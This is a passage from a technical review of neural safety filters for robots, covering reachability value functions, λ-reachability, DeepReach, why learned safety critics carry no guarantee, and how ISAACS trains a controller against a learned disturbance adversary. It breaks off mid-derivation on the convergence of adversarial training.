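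y = min{ g(xₜ), g(xₜ₊₁), …, g(xₜ₊ₙ₋₁), b }

The parameter λ sets how many steps ahead the target covers, which is 1/(1 − λ) on average. The last entry, b, is the network's estimate V(xₜ₊ₙ) with probability δⁿ, and otherwise a number so large that it never determines the minimum. If λ = 0, n is always 1 and the average target is the one given by the discounted equation of 2019, with δ in place of γ.

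With this rule, accuracy and stability no longer depend on the same number. The rule is a contraction for any δ below 1, and its contraction factor is the average of δⁿ. At λ = δ = 0.99 that factor is about 0.5, so each full pass halves the error, whereas the one-step rule with γ = 0.99 removes only 1% of it. With δ fixed, the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1.

The proof also shows that the solution still overestimates safety for any λ below 1. In the example with a margin of +1 and an unavoidable failure at −1 after k steps, the value at λ = δ = 0.99 is 1 − 2 × 0.99ᵏ × (1 + 0.01k). The state is therefore wrongly classed as safe when failure is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 steps for the discounted equation at γ = 0.99.

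Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot as it walked on flat ground, walked on rough ground, or dodged balls. The robot's policy was fixed, and the critic only had to predict whether the robot would stay safe. In the discounted baseline, γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. In the table, "warning time" is the share of the time before a failure during which the critic had already given a warning. Each cell lists the result for λ = 0.99 first, then the result for the discounted baseline.

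| Task | Warning time | Doomed states called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% / 22.05% | 0.21% / 49.31% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 97.92% / 21.94% | 6.49% / 59.68% |
| Dodging balls, simulated | 99.40% / 22.61% | 6.12% / 60.47% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 80.91% / 62.07% | 20.31% / 45.21% |
| Dodging balls, real robot | 73.59% / 13.52% | 30.54% / 72.20% |

These gaps are large, but the comparison favours methods that learn quickly. In simulation, both critics had only 2,000 gradient steps, and the target network moved 5% of the way towards the current one every ten steps. In that time, one-step updates could not spread information about a failure very far back to earlier states. The result is good evidence that longer targets learn faster, but weaker evidence about what the discounted method would eventually learn with long training and γ closer to 1. For the real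 robot, both critics trained for 10,000 steps, but the λ version had extra loss terms, one of which directly trained the sign of the value.

In simulation, a critic fitted directly to the smallest margin in each complete recording did about as well as λ-reachability. Chen and colleagues treat it as an ideal reference, because recordings outside a controlled experiment rarely divide into complete episodes. On the real robot, looking further ahead did not always help. On flat ground, λ = 0.5 gave the best warning-time result, 84.26%, perhaps because noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict than in simulation.

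The method also counters the trap of the broken-down car. A needlessly low estimate can reinforce itself through the minimum, so Chen and colleagues start the network at a strongly safe value everywhere. They also train two critics and use the higher estimate, whereas soft actor-critic uses the lower. They do not learn a controller, but they suggest adding their targets to soft actor-critic. Long recordings would cause a new difficulty there, because a recording made under an old policy shows the margins that policy achieved, which may be lower than those the current policy could achieve.

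### Keeping the boundary exact under discounting

The 2019 equation shifts the boundary of the safe set because it averages a positive margin now with a negative one later. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* avoids this by multiplying later margins by a positive factor, which never changes their sign. The paper develops the theory in continuous time, for reaching a target, and notes that avoiding failure works the same way. In discrete time, the equation for avoiding failure becomes

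V(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over u of V(x′) }

It is a contraction with factor γ, by the same argument as before. In the example, a doomed state k steps from failure has value −γᵏ, which is negative for every k. A low γ therefore no longer enlarges the claimed safe set, so there is no need to raise γ towards 1.

But the size of the value no longer measures the safety margin. If the machine can stay safe forever, discounting shrinks later positive margins towards zero, so the smallest discounted margin over an infinite future is exactly zero. The broken-down car has a value of 0 whether it is 5 m or 500 m from the wall. A filter can't use a positive threshold ε as a cushion, because no safe state would pass it. Distant failures also have values just below zero. At γ = 0.9, a failure 50 steps away gives −0.005. The exact solution separates such a state from a safe one, but a small network error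 can erase the difference.

The paper tests the operator on two small systems. In the first, a controller pushes a point mass along a line towards a target position and speed. The learned values closely match a numerical reference, but every state can eventually reach the target, so there is no boundary to compare. The second system tests the central claim, using a car model with three state variables, a fixed speed and a limited turning rate that must avoid a disc. The learned boundary lines up well with the boundary from an undiscounted grid solution, although the two value functions differ in magnitude. The paper shows this match in a plot but gives no error rate.

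Training used a known model and tried every input in a finite set at each sampled state, which is closer to dynamic programming than to learning from experience. Neither system had a disturbance. The paper also leaves open whether training converges once a network replaces the exact values, because an update followed by fitting the network may not be a contraction.

### Fitting the differential equation directly

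DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network without Bellman targets. It starts from the continuous-time form of the safety game over a finite horizon T. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin the controller can maintain from time t until T. At the end it equals g(x), and before that it satisfies

min{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

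The left-hand side is the residual, which is zero everywhere for the true value. Training draws random states and times, computes the network's residual there, and adjusts the weights to bring it closer to zero. The condition at time T determines the correct solution, and training propagates that condition backwards to earlier times. The method needs no discount factor, so it avoids the optimistic bias that discounting introduces, but the value covers only the chosen horizon.

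This approach needs the equations of motion, usually in a form where the inputs enter linearly, so that the best u and worst d are easy to compute. Reinforcement learning can work from a simulator alone, but DeepReach can sample any state directly, including dangerous ones that a reinforcement learner might rarely visit. A low residual at the sampled points does not bound the error in V at other states, so a DeepReach solution needs separate verification before anyone relies on it.

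## Why a learned safety value function carries no guarantee

The exact V keeps a system safe because the fallback policy leads from every state with V(x) ≥ 0 to another such state, whatever the disturbance. A neural critic only approximates V, and if it gets the sign wrong at even one reachable state, this guarantee can fail. A safety filter built on the critic can fail in at least six ways.

### A low training loss says little about the boundary

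Training reduces the critic's average squared error over stored transitions, but a safety filter depends on the sign of the critic's output near the edge of the safe set. Suppose one critic is off by 0.01 everywhere, and another is exact except at 1% of states, where it is off by 0.1. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0001. With the first critic, the filter can accept a doomed state only if its true value is between −0.01 and 0. With the second, it can accept states with true values as low as −0.1. A low loss therefore does not rule out dangerous errors along the boundary, which a competent policy rarely visits.

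*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in the reward critic of ordinary reinforcement learning do no harm as long as the critic ranks the inputs correctly, whereas a critic that underestimates costs can produce unsafe policies. Adding 0.1 to every output of a safety critic would not change which inputs it ranks highest, but the filter would pass every state with a true value of −0.1 or more.

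Jang and Xiao (2026) observe in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that the error of a learned value "carries no preferred sign". They retrained six earlier methods, each of which uses one model for many obstacle layouts, and tested them on a car with three state variables, for which the true value can be computed on a grid. Each method marked unsafe states as safe or caused collisions in at least one of nine settings. One network covered at least 98% of the true safe set in every setting, but in its worst setting, 14.6% of the runs that started from states it had classified as safe ended in a collision.

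Fitting the differential equation, as DeepReach does, can make the learned value overstate safety. The true V has kinks, for example where passing an obstacle on the left and on the right are equally good. Random training points almost never fall on a kink, so a function can satisfy the equation everywhere else and still join the pieces wrongly. Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, any continuous function of bounded slope lies on or above V if it satisfies the equation away from kinks and has the right values at the end of the horizon. In their tests with DeepReach networks trained for one scene, the car still collided in 0.2–0.7% of runs, which they attribute to this effect. The rate was 13.2% for a ten-variable quadrotor in a large room. No trained network fits the equation as closely as the theorem assumes, so ordinary approximation error probably explains some of these collisions.

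*ConDR* (2026) also points out that the usual loss penalises residuals of both signs equally, although only one sign makes unsafe states pass as safe, by pushing the learned value above the true one. A residual of the other sign only enlarges the set marked unsafe.

### Small errors in the equation add up

Let W be the learned value, B[W] the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation, and V_γ that equation's exact solution. Suppose W satisfies the equation to within r at every state. Since B shrinks differences by the factor γ,

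|W − V_γ| ≤ |W − B[W]| + |B[W] − B[V_γ]| ≤ r + γ × (the largest |W − V_γ| at any state)

and therefore the largest error is at most r/(1 − γ). *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses a bound with the same factor to limit how far a value moves when a finite set of models replaces the full range. At γ = 0.99, an r of 0.01 allows an error of 1. In a problem whose margins run from −1 to 1, that is enough to make a state with a value of −1 look like one on the boundary. Nor do engineers usually know r, because it is the largest error over all states and training only measures an average over some of them.

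The broken-down car 5 m from the wall is a case where the bound is reached. With γ = 0.99, an estimate of 4 produces a target of 0.05 + 3.96 = 4.01. The estimate satisfies the equation to within 0.01, but it is 1 below the true value of 5.

That error is on the cautious side. Errors on the dangerous side build up along a path to failure, because the target at each step contains the estimate for the next. Take again the machine that has a margin of +1 now and will fail at −1 in k steps whatever it does. If the learned value exceeds its target by 0.01 at every step before the failure, it equals

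W = 1 − 2γᵏ + 0.01 × (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The table lists how many steps before the failure the doomed state begins to look safe.

| γ | Equation solved exactly | Equation off by 0.01 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 41 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 87 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 99 |

A low γ makes the value optimistic. Raising γ removes that optimism but lets the critic's errors accumulate over more steps. In this example, those errors limit the warning to about 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, however close γ is to 1. This limit is the worst case, because errors of varying sign would partly cancel, but maximising over a noisy critic tends to give the errors the same sign.

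### What the fallback policy loses by following the critic

Now suppose training went far better, and W is within ε of the true, undiscounted V at every state. The fallback policy picks the input û with the best worst-case W at the next state. Let u* be the input that is best under V. Then, for every disturbance d in D,

V(f(x, û, d)) ≥ W(f(x, û, d)) − ε
≥ min over d′ of W(f(x, û, d′)) − ε
≥ min over d′ of W(f(x, u*, d′)) − ε
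≥ min over d′ of V(f(x, u*, d′)) − 2ε
≥ V(x) − 2ε

The first and fourth lines use the error bound, and the third holds because û is the best input under W. The last line follows from the Isaacs equation. With the exact V, the fallback policy never loses value, but here it can lose up to 2ε at every step.

For example, suppose the critic is always accurate to within 0.01, and one input keeps the true value at 1 while another lowers it to 0.98. If the critic underestimates the first value by 0.01 and overestimates the second by 0.01, both inputs score 0.99 and the fallback policy may pick the worse one. If this happens at every step, a margin of 1 falls to zero after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten decisions a second.

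Reward problems have a similar but milder bound. A lemma in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) shows that a policy that follows values accurate to within ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total, or 1.98 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Discounting keeps this total finite, and the policy loses only some reward. The safety game has no discount, so the losses can keep adding up, and once V is negative the worst disturbance can force a failure.

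A higher switching threshold solves only part of this problem. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, prove that if the critic's error is at most ε wherever the filter consults it, any state or input that scores ε or more is safe. A threshold of at least ε therefore keeps the filter from accepting unsafe states or inputs, but it doesn't improve the fallback policy's choices after the switch. With a threshold of 1 and ε = 0.01, the true value at the switch is at least 0.99, but if it falls by 0.02 per step, it can drop below zero in 50 steps. Doubling the threshold roughly doubles that time, but no fixed threshold restores the guarantee that a safe state always leads to another safe state.

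The theorem also takes ε as given. Li and colleagues write that it is hard to know in general when such a bound holds, and they left their own thresholds at zero.

### Maximising over a noisy critic

The algorithm looks for the highest of the critic's estimates when it chooses an input or computes a target. Even if the error in each estimate averages zero, the highest estimate is too high on average, because an input with a large positive error is more likely to be selected. Suppose a state is doomed and ten inputs all have a true value of −0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate averages +0.05 and is positive about 82% of the time.

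When a reward critic overestimates the value of an input, the machine tries that input and receives less reward than expected. An overestimate by a safety critic makes the filter accept a state from which failure is unavoidable, and the error also enters the training targets for earlier states.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the opposite bias. The algorithms they studied limit an expected total cost, so the algorithms search for the lowest cost estimate and end up with one that is too low. For two standard methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian, they compared the critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training across several environments. Gao and colleagues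 consider this a key cause of such methods' constraint violations during learning.

The usual remedy is to take the lower estimate of two critics, as soft actor-critic does. In the ten-input example, using two critics with independent errors lowers the average of the highest estimate to −0.03, but with 100 inputs it rises to +0.04. Real pairs of critics reduce overestimation less than independent ones would, because both networks learn from the same replay buffer and share many of their errors. An adversary searches for the lowest value, so it tends to select underestimates. This makes the critic too cautious, but nothing ensures that it cancels the overestimates the controller selects.

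*Don't Trade Off Safety* trains a larger group of critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to the average cost estimate. The equivalent for a safety value is to subtract that multiple. This helps where the critics disagree, but it also rules out some safe policies.

A wider search also finds inputs that really are better. Li and colleagues take the maximum over several inputs near the actor's choice. On a simulated quadrotor, raising the number of inputs from 8 to 32 eliminated the violations they had observed, although the quadrotor ended up further from its target.

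### States and dynamics missing from the training data

Selection is most harmful among inputs absent from the training data, where the critic's output is pure extrapolation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses recorded data because the learner cannot experiment under extreme driving conditions. To avoid what the paper calls "out-of-distribution optimistic bias", it replaces the search over all inputs with a regression that suppresses implausibly favourable estimates.

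A critic's error also varies by region, while a threshold is usually a single number. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, argue that this makes fixed thresholds unreliable where training data are thin. They tested a fixed threshold, chosen for the best balance of safety and task performance, on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. Without a filter, the learned value was in the unsafe range for 287 of 1,000 steps on average, and the car reached 5.9 goals per run. With the fixed threshold, the value was still in the unsafe range for 140 steps, although the fallback policy was in control for 435, and the car reached 1.2 goals per run.

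Their own filter raises its threshold when the critic's recent estimates have exceeded their training targets, and it reduced the count to between 20 and 54 steps, depending on its settings. All these counts are based on the learned value rather than on collisions, so if the value is wrong, a filter can improve its score without preventing any crashes.

Comparing a critic with its own targets also fails to reveal errors in the training dynamics. For the braking car, the nominal value p − v²/8 satisfies the safety equation with zero residual when the brakes are healthy, but it is wrong for a car with weak brakes.

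Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrate this with another simulated car. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how the car's situation will change, on 1,500 recorded runs, and then trained a safety critic on the model's predictions. For the test, they added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The adaptive threshold of Huriot and colleagues did not respond, because the gap between estimate and target stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit the obstacle. A second filter, which uses disagreement among several prediction networks as its warning signal, also failed because the networks all made similar wrong predictions. The difference between the predicted and observed situations did rise sharply, but a filter can measure it only once the car is already in the zone.

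The same problem arises when critics trained in simulation are used on real robots. In Chen and colleagues' humanoid tests on flat ground, the critic at λ = 0.99 missed about 0.2% of doomed states in simulation and about 20% on the real robot.

### An adversary weaker than the real worst case

Computing the true V requires the worst disturbance in D at every step. For a large system nobody can compute that disturbance, so adversarial methods train a second network to find it. If the network finds only a weaker one, the values come out too high. Suppose the adversary for the braking car learns to remove 0.5 m/s² of braking when the bound allows 1 m/s². The car then always brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more during training, and even a perfect critic learns

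V(p, v) = p − v²/7

At 6 m/s, this value marks every distance from about 5.1 m up to 6 m as safe, although the worst allowed disturbance would make the car hit the wall. The critic is exact for the game it was trained on, so neither the training loss nor a test against the same adversary can reveal the problem.

Hsu and colleagues explain in the ISAACS paper that simulating a poor fallback policy only makes the filter more conservative, because it rejects states that a better policy could have saved, but simulating a poor disturbance policy can make the filter accept a state from which another disturbance would cause a failure. Even with their five-variable race car, simulation against the learned adversary wrongly predicted safety for 12% of the states from which the true worst-case disturbance makes the controller fail.

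### What good test results show

Learned filters still often work well. Li and colleagues kept their thresholds at zero and trained two simulated robots to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Over five training runs, one robot exceeded the limit for an average of 0.5 steps per episode, and the other almost never did. On the race car, a small positive threshold was enough to achieve a 100% safe rate.

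One reason is that the derivations above assume the worst case at every step, which tests rarely produce. At 6 m/s, a tenth of a second of full braking with healthy brakes raises the car's true value by about 0.2 m. In the same time, a critic accurate to within 0.01 m can make the fallback policy lose at most 0.02 m. With healthy brakes, the car therefore gains margin much faster than the critic's errors can reduce it. If the brakes stay at their weakest, there is no such gain to offset the losses.

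A single crash in testing from a state marked safe proves the filter wrong, provided the disturbance stayed within D. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the failure rate under the tested conditions is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. For a fleet that meets those conditions 100,000 times a day, this bound still allows about 300 failures a day. The bound does not apply to other conditions, such as disturbances that the test did not include.

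Feng and colleagues count a state as false-safe if the critic marks it safe but a run from that state under the learned policy fails. They note that this count measures whether the value and the policy are consistent, so it does not allow a fair comparison between methods. A critic that marks only a few obviously harmless states as safe would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of states that each method marks as safe.

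The survey by Ganai and colleagues concludes that solutions found by reinforcement learning must still be verified. Whether a safety filter carries a guarantee depends on how it checks inputs, as the experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* show. They use a simulated car with more than 40 observation variables and unknown dynamics. Two of the filters rely on a fallback policy and a value function learned by the same method. One tests whether the learned value is high enough, and the other simulates the fallback policy before allowing an input. Only the second is provably valid, because this car is known to be safe once it has stopped, and the simulation shows whether the fallback policy can stop it.

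## How ISAACS trains a controller against an adversary

ISAACS trains one neural network to find damaging disturbances and another to withstand them. Hsu and colleagues released the method in late 2022 and published it at a learning and control conference in June 2023. ISAACS applies soft actor-critic to the discounted Isaacs equation and takes the idea of a learned opponent from earlier work on robots trained with ordinary rewards.

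### Adversarial reinforcement learning before ISAACS

The idea of treating nature as an opponent comes from H∞ control, a branch of robust control. Michael Littman brought contests against an opponent into reinforcement learning in 1994, for problems small enough to store in a table. In 2005 Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya added a learned "disturber" to the usual actor and critic. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They reasoned that many simulator errors act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than the simulator assumes pushes back harder on a robot's feet.

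Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) improves the controller for some iterations while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the controller stays fixed, and repeats. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. Engineers choose where the adversary may push and how hard. Very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can always prevent the controller from doing its task.

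Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with different random seeds on each of five simulated machines. On the four harder machines, RARL policies earned more reward on average than policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary, even in tests with no disturbance. The best policies differed less, with RARL's scoring higher on two machines (for example, 5,444 against 5,093 on a running robot called HalfCheetah), the same on one and slightly lower on two. Part of the benefit was therefore that fewer training runs turned out badly. RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the robots' mass or friction changed.

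RARL adds up rewards, whereas ISAACS uses the smallest margin along the trajectory. ISAACS also trains both players on one shared critic and reuses stored experience instead of collecting new trajectories for every update, as RARL does.

### Why random disturbances are a weak substitute

Domain randomization is simpler than training an adversary. It trains the controller in simulations where conditions such as friction, mass or wind vary at random, and the controller learns to do well on average.

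Suppose a robot receives 20 pushes along a line, each drawn independently and uniformly between −dₘₐₓ and dₘₐₓ. A single push has a variance of dₘₐₓ²/3, so the total has a standard deviation of √(20/3) dₘₐₓ, or about 2.6 dₘₐₓ, because the pushes mostly cancel. An adversary that always pushes the same way reaches 20 dₘₐₓ. Random pushes reach at least half of that in a given direction about once in 33,000 episodes, and at least 90% of it about once in 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A controller trained on random pushes will therefore practically never experience the attack that matters most, a sustained push in one direction.

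Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gameplay Filters* that the chance of random disturbances resembling the worst case falls exponentially with the number of components in the disturbance. In the ISAACS paper's race-car simulator, the disturbance has five components and an episode lasts up to 200 steps, so an attack lasting all 200 steps consists of 1,000 numbers.

Drawing one push per episode and holding it constant avoids the cancellation and gives a total with a standard deviation of about 11.5 dₘₐₓ. But the most damaging push often depends on what the machine is doing, and a constant push can't respond to that. Pinto and colleagues' adversary learned to vary its push against a pole balanced on a moving cart. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction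 of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more.

Randomization can still work well when the goal is good average performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) compared it with adversarial training on three simulated robots. The table gives the average reward on eight test tasks in which different body parts had unusually high or low friction.

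| Robot | No disturbance in training | Random mass and friction | One adversary | Three adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 |

Randomization performed best on two robots. On Half-Cheetah it did worse than training with no disturbance, because the policy learned to run well at low friction but earned less reward at other friction levels. These tests used preset friction levels and did not search for the disturbance that would hurt a given policy most, so they provide little evidence about the worst case, which a safety filter must withstand. The ISAACS race-car tests did include worst-case disturbances, and in them the controller trained with random disturbances was much less robust than the one trained against an adversary.

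### Training before the contest starts

ISAACS has three networks, whose weights are written ω, θ and φ:

- the critic Q_ω(x, u, d), which estimates the safety value after control u and disturbance d in state x
- the controller π_θ(u | x), which gives a probability distribution over controls
- the adversary π_φ(d | x), which gives a probability distribution over disturbances in D

For the race car, Hsu and colleagues first trained the controller with ordinary soft actor-critic and no disturbance. They then froze the controller and trained an adversary, also with soft actor-critic, to make it fail. Joint training started from these two policies, so both players began with some competence. A controller with random initial weights would crash under almost any disturbance, and an adversary would learn little from beating it.

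### Playing an episode

Joint training consists of rounds, each with many simulated episodes. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a start state from a fixed distribution P₀ and an opponent from a stored collection of past adversaries. The current controller plays in every episode.

At each step, the controller samples an action u and the opponent samples an action d, both based on the current state x. The simulator computes the next state x′, and the algorithm stores the transition (x, u, d, x′, g′) in the replay buffer, where g′ = g(x′) is the safety margin at x′. The networks learn from batches of these transitions, including some generated by earlier versions of the controller and opponent.

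### The critic's target

For each transition in a batch, the algorithm computes

y = (1 − γ) g′ + γ min{ g′, Q′ }

where γ is the discount factor and Q′ = Q_ω′(x′, u′, d′) is the estimate of the target network, the slowly changing copy of the critic with weights ω′. The inputs u′ and d′ are fresh draws from the current controller and the current adversary at x′. The critic then takes a gradient step to reduce its loss, the average of (Q_ω(x, u, d) − y)² over the batch.

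This is the discounted safety equation with two changes. First, it uses the next state's margin, because ISAACS defines Q(x, u, d) as the value of the state that u and d lead to. Second, the two actors supply the inputs, replacing the Isaacs equation's search for the best u against the worst d. If either actor chooses badly, the target is wrong even when the critic fits it perfectly.

Take g′ = 0.3, Q′ = −0.2 and γ = 0.95. Then

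y = 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × min{0.3, −0.2} = 0.015 − 0.19 = −0.175

The next state is outside the failure set, but the critic predicts that the adversary will force a failure later, so the target is negative. If instead g′ = −0.1 and Q′ = 0.4, the minimum is −0.1 and y = −0.1, because the machine has already failed and a good position afterwards doesn't undo the failure.

The target has no entropy term. Soft actor-critic's usual bonus of −α log π(u′ | x′) could change the sign of a safety critic's estimate. With α = 0.05 and log π = −5, it would add 0.25 and turn the estimate of −0.2 into +0.05, so a doomed state would look safe. ISAACS puts the entropy terms only in the actors' losses, and its successor *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does the same.

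The same training loop works with the discounted reach-avoid equation, which Nguyen and colleagues use to train a walking robot to reach a stable stance without falling.

### The two actors' losses

The controller and the adversary learn from the same critic but move its estimate in opposite directions. The controller minimizes

L(θ) = average over stored (x, d) of [ −Q_ω(x, ũ, d) + α_u log π_θ(ũ | x) ]

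and the adversary minimizes

L(φ) = average over stored (x, u) of [ Q_ω(x, u, d̃) + α_d log π_φ(d̃ | x) ]

Here ũ and d̃ are newly sampled from the current controller and adversary. The first term moves the controller towards inputs with a high estimated safety value and the adversary towards disturbances with a low one. The second term penalises policies that concentrate on a few inputs, so both players keep exploring. The weights α_u and α_d set the strength of this penalty, and Hsu and colleagues gradually reduce them during training.

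The disturbance d in L(θ) comes from the replay buffer, so the controller improves its average result against disturbances that adversaries applied in similar states. The loss includes no search for the worst d against each new ũ. Any resistance to the worst case must come from the adversaries, which supply the disturbances in the buffer and d′ in the critic's target. Wang and colleagues instead sample both inputs from the current policies when they update the actors.

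A stored transition also limits what the critic can learn, because x′ resulted from one particular d. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) removes this limit for a safety filter trained inside a learned world model. Each stored transition includes the parameters of the model's predicted distribution, so the algorithm can draw a new next state for the current adversary at every update without running the world model again. The method also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate when it updates either actor.

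### Why the adversary learns faster

ISAACS updates the critic and the adversary at every gradient step but the controller only at every τ-th step, so that the adversary stays close to its best response to the current controller. If the controller were updated more often, it would spend much of its training against attacks aimed at an earlier version of itself, and the critic's values would be too high.

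The Isaacs equation lets the disturbance react to the control input, but the ISAACS adversary receives only the state. Updating the adversary more often than the controller partly makes up for this. Once the controller is nearly deterministic, the state nearly determines the control input u, so an adversary that has had time to adapt can learn the right response without observing u. The controller also stays fixed between its updates, which makes the adversary's learning problem easier.

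Later methods keep the difference in learning speed but implement it differently. The 2026 world-model method has a separate update interval for each actor, while Oh and colleagues give the adversary a higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues prove that training with different learning rates converges locally, under conditions that matter in practice. None of this ensures that the adversary finds the worst disturbance, because it can learn quickly and still settle on a weaker one.

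### Why old opponents stay in the game

A controller that trains against a single adversary can overfit to that adversary's behavior. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls a crosswind. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north. It then does well against this adversary but may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south.

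They tested this by pairing controllers with adversaries from other training runs. Controllers trained against one adversary scored well against it but very poorly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same limits. Controllers trained against three adversaries at once held up much better. On Hopper, however, performance in unfamiliar conditions improved as the number of adversaries increased to three, then began to decline with more, possibly because each adversary got less practice.

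Hsu and colleagues cite work by Vinitsky and colleagues as their reason for drawing opponents from a collection. Vinitsky and colleagues train several adversaries side by side from different random starting weights, whereas Hsu and colleagues keep past versions of a single adversary. Keeping past versions requires no extra training, but because they all come from one network, they may miss the same weaknesses in the controller.

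ISAACS keeps a leaderboard of stored controllers and adversaries, with a separate list for each. At the end of each round, it adds the current controller and adversary to their lists and simulates several episodes for every new pairing. If each list already holds ten policies, adding one to each creates 21 new pairings. The controller wins an episode if it stays safe, and otherwise the adversary wins. If a list exceeds its capacity, ISAACS drops the policy with the lowest overall win rate from that list.

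The win rates also determine how often the controller meets each opponent in the next round. If mᵢ is the total win rate of adversary i across all stored controllers, the algorithm draws it with probability

exp(mᵢ) / (exp(m₁) + exp(m₂) + … )

This formula, called a softmax, makes stronger adversaries more likely to be chosen but never excludes a stored one. Suppose three adversaries win 30%, 20% and 10% of their episodes. If the totals are sums over three stored controllers, they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the probabilities are about 44%, 32% and 24%. With ten stored controllers, the totals are 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A longer list of controllers therefore makes the strongest adversary more likely to be chosen, even if no adversary has improved.

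Ranking by overall win rate can also drop the only adversary that exploits a rare weakness, because that adversary may beat few of the stored controllers. The current controller could then lose its defence against that attack without any change in its ranking.

Old opponents also have a limited effect on the critic. They determine which states an episode visits and which disturbances the buffer contains, but d′ in the critic's target always comes from the current adversary. If the current adversary no longer uses an old attack, the target reflects that attack only in the first step, which comes from the stored transition, and assumes the current adversary's policy from then on.

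### Letting the adversary see the control input

An adversary that receives only the state, and not the controller's action, is at a disadvantage while the controller is still random. In the earlier example, a car can steer 1 m to either side of a post before a gust moves it another 0.5 m. If the car now needs 0.9 m of clearance, a gust against the steering leaves it 0.5 m from the centre line, with a margin of −0.4 m, so the state is unsafe. A gust in the same direction as the steering gives a margin of +0.6 m.

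If the controller steers left or right with equal probability, an adversary that can't observe the choice opposes it only half the time. The average margin is +0.1 m, so a critic trained against this adversary marks the state as safe. An adversary that observes the steering always opposes it, and the critic learns the correct value of −0.4 m. The entropy term makes random steering likely early in training because it rewards randomness in the controller's actions.

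Oh and colleagues therefore use an adversary π_d(d | x, u). To compute the critic's target, they first draw u′ from the controller, then d′ from the adversary given x′ and u′. This matches the order of moves in the Isaacs equation at every step, whereas ISAACS approximates that order through the relative learning speeds of the controller and adversary.

Their smoother filter also needs this adversary while it runs. It looks for the input closest to the task policy's that still has a high enough safety value against the adversary's reply. This search can include inputs that the trained controller would never choose. The adversary may have no good reply to those inputs, so an unsafe one could pass the filter.

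To reduce this risk, Oh and colleagues train another adversary after the joint training. They collect controllers from different stages of several training runs with different random seeds, sample states and inputs from these controllers' episodes, and train the adversary to choose the disturbance with the lowest critic value for each sample. This exposes the adversary to a much wider range of inputs. But it still learns from the critic, so it can't learn that a disturbance is dangerous if the critic scores it as harmless.

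### A best-effort policy

The trained controller is a best effort that, as Hsu and colleagues write, "does not intrinsically guarantee safety". The leaderboard ranks policies only against opponents that training has already produced, so it can't reveal an attack that the adversary has missed.

Hsu and colleagues call the trained controller an "untrusted oracle". Their guarantee comes from a runtime check that accounts for every disturbance in D and uses the controller only to suggest a way out of danger.

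Researchers were still training a fallback policy, an adversary and a safety critic together in late 2026. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' version to a simulated game between two robots, with 62 observed variables and 12 control inputs per robot. The paper describes the result as a scalable approximation to the exact analysis, which would yield a perfect safety filter.

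## Whether the adversarial training converges, and to what

When one network trains on a fixed loss, small enough gradient steps keep lowering that loss. Adversarial training has no quantity that must keep improving, because the adversary lowers the same score that the controller raises. For example, the robot that leans north because its adversary always sends wind from the north learns to lean south if the adversary switches to a south wind. The adversary then switches back, and the two can repeat this cycle for as long as training lasts.

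*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes a wind-farm controller trained in rounds against adversaries that falsify its sensor readings. During training, the controller lost some important behaviours and then relearned them, and performance rose after the sixth round.

### A game with two weights

Suppose the controller has a single weight θ and the adversary a single weight ψ. The controller maximises and the adversary minimises

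J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4

If the controller commits to some θ, the adversary's best reply is ψ = −2θ, which gives J = θ²/2 − 2θ² + θ² = −θ²/2. The controller therefore does best at θ = 0, where the adversary's best reply is ψ = 0, so the origin is the solution of the game.

Now let both players take small gradient steps at the same time, with the adversary's learning rate τ times the controller's. Then

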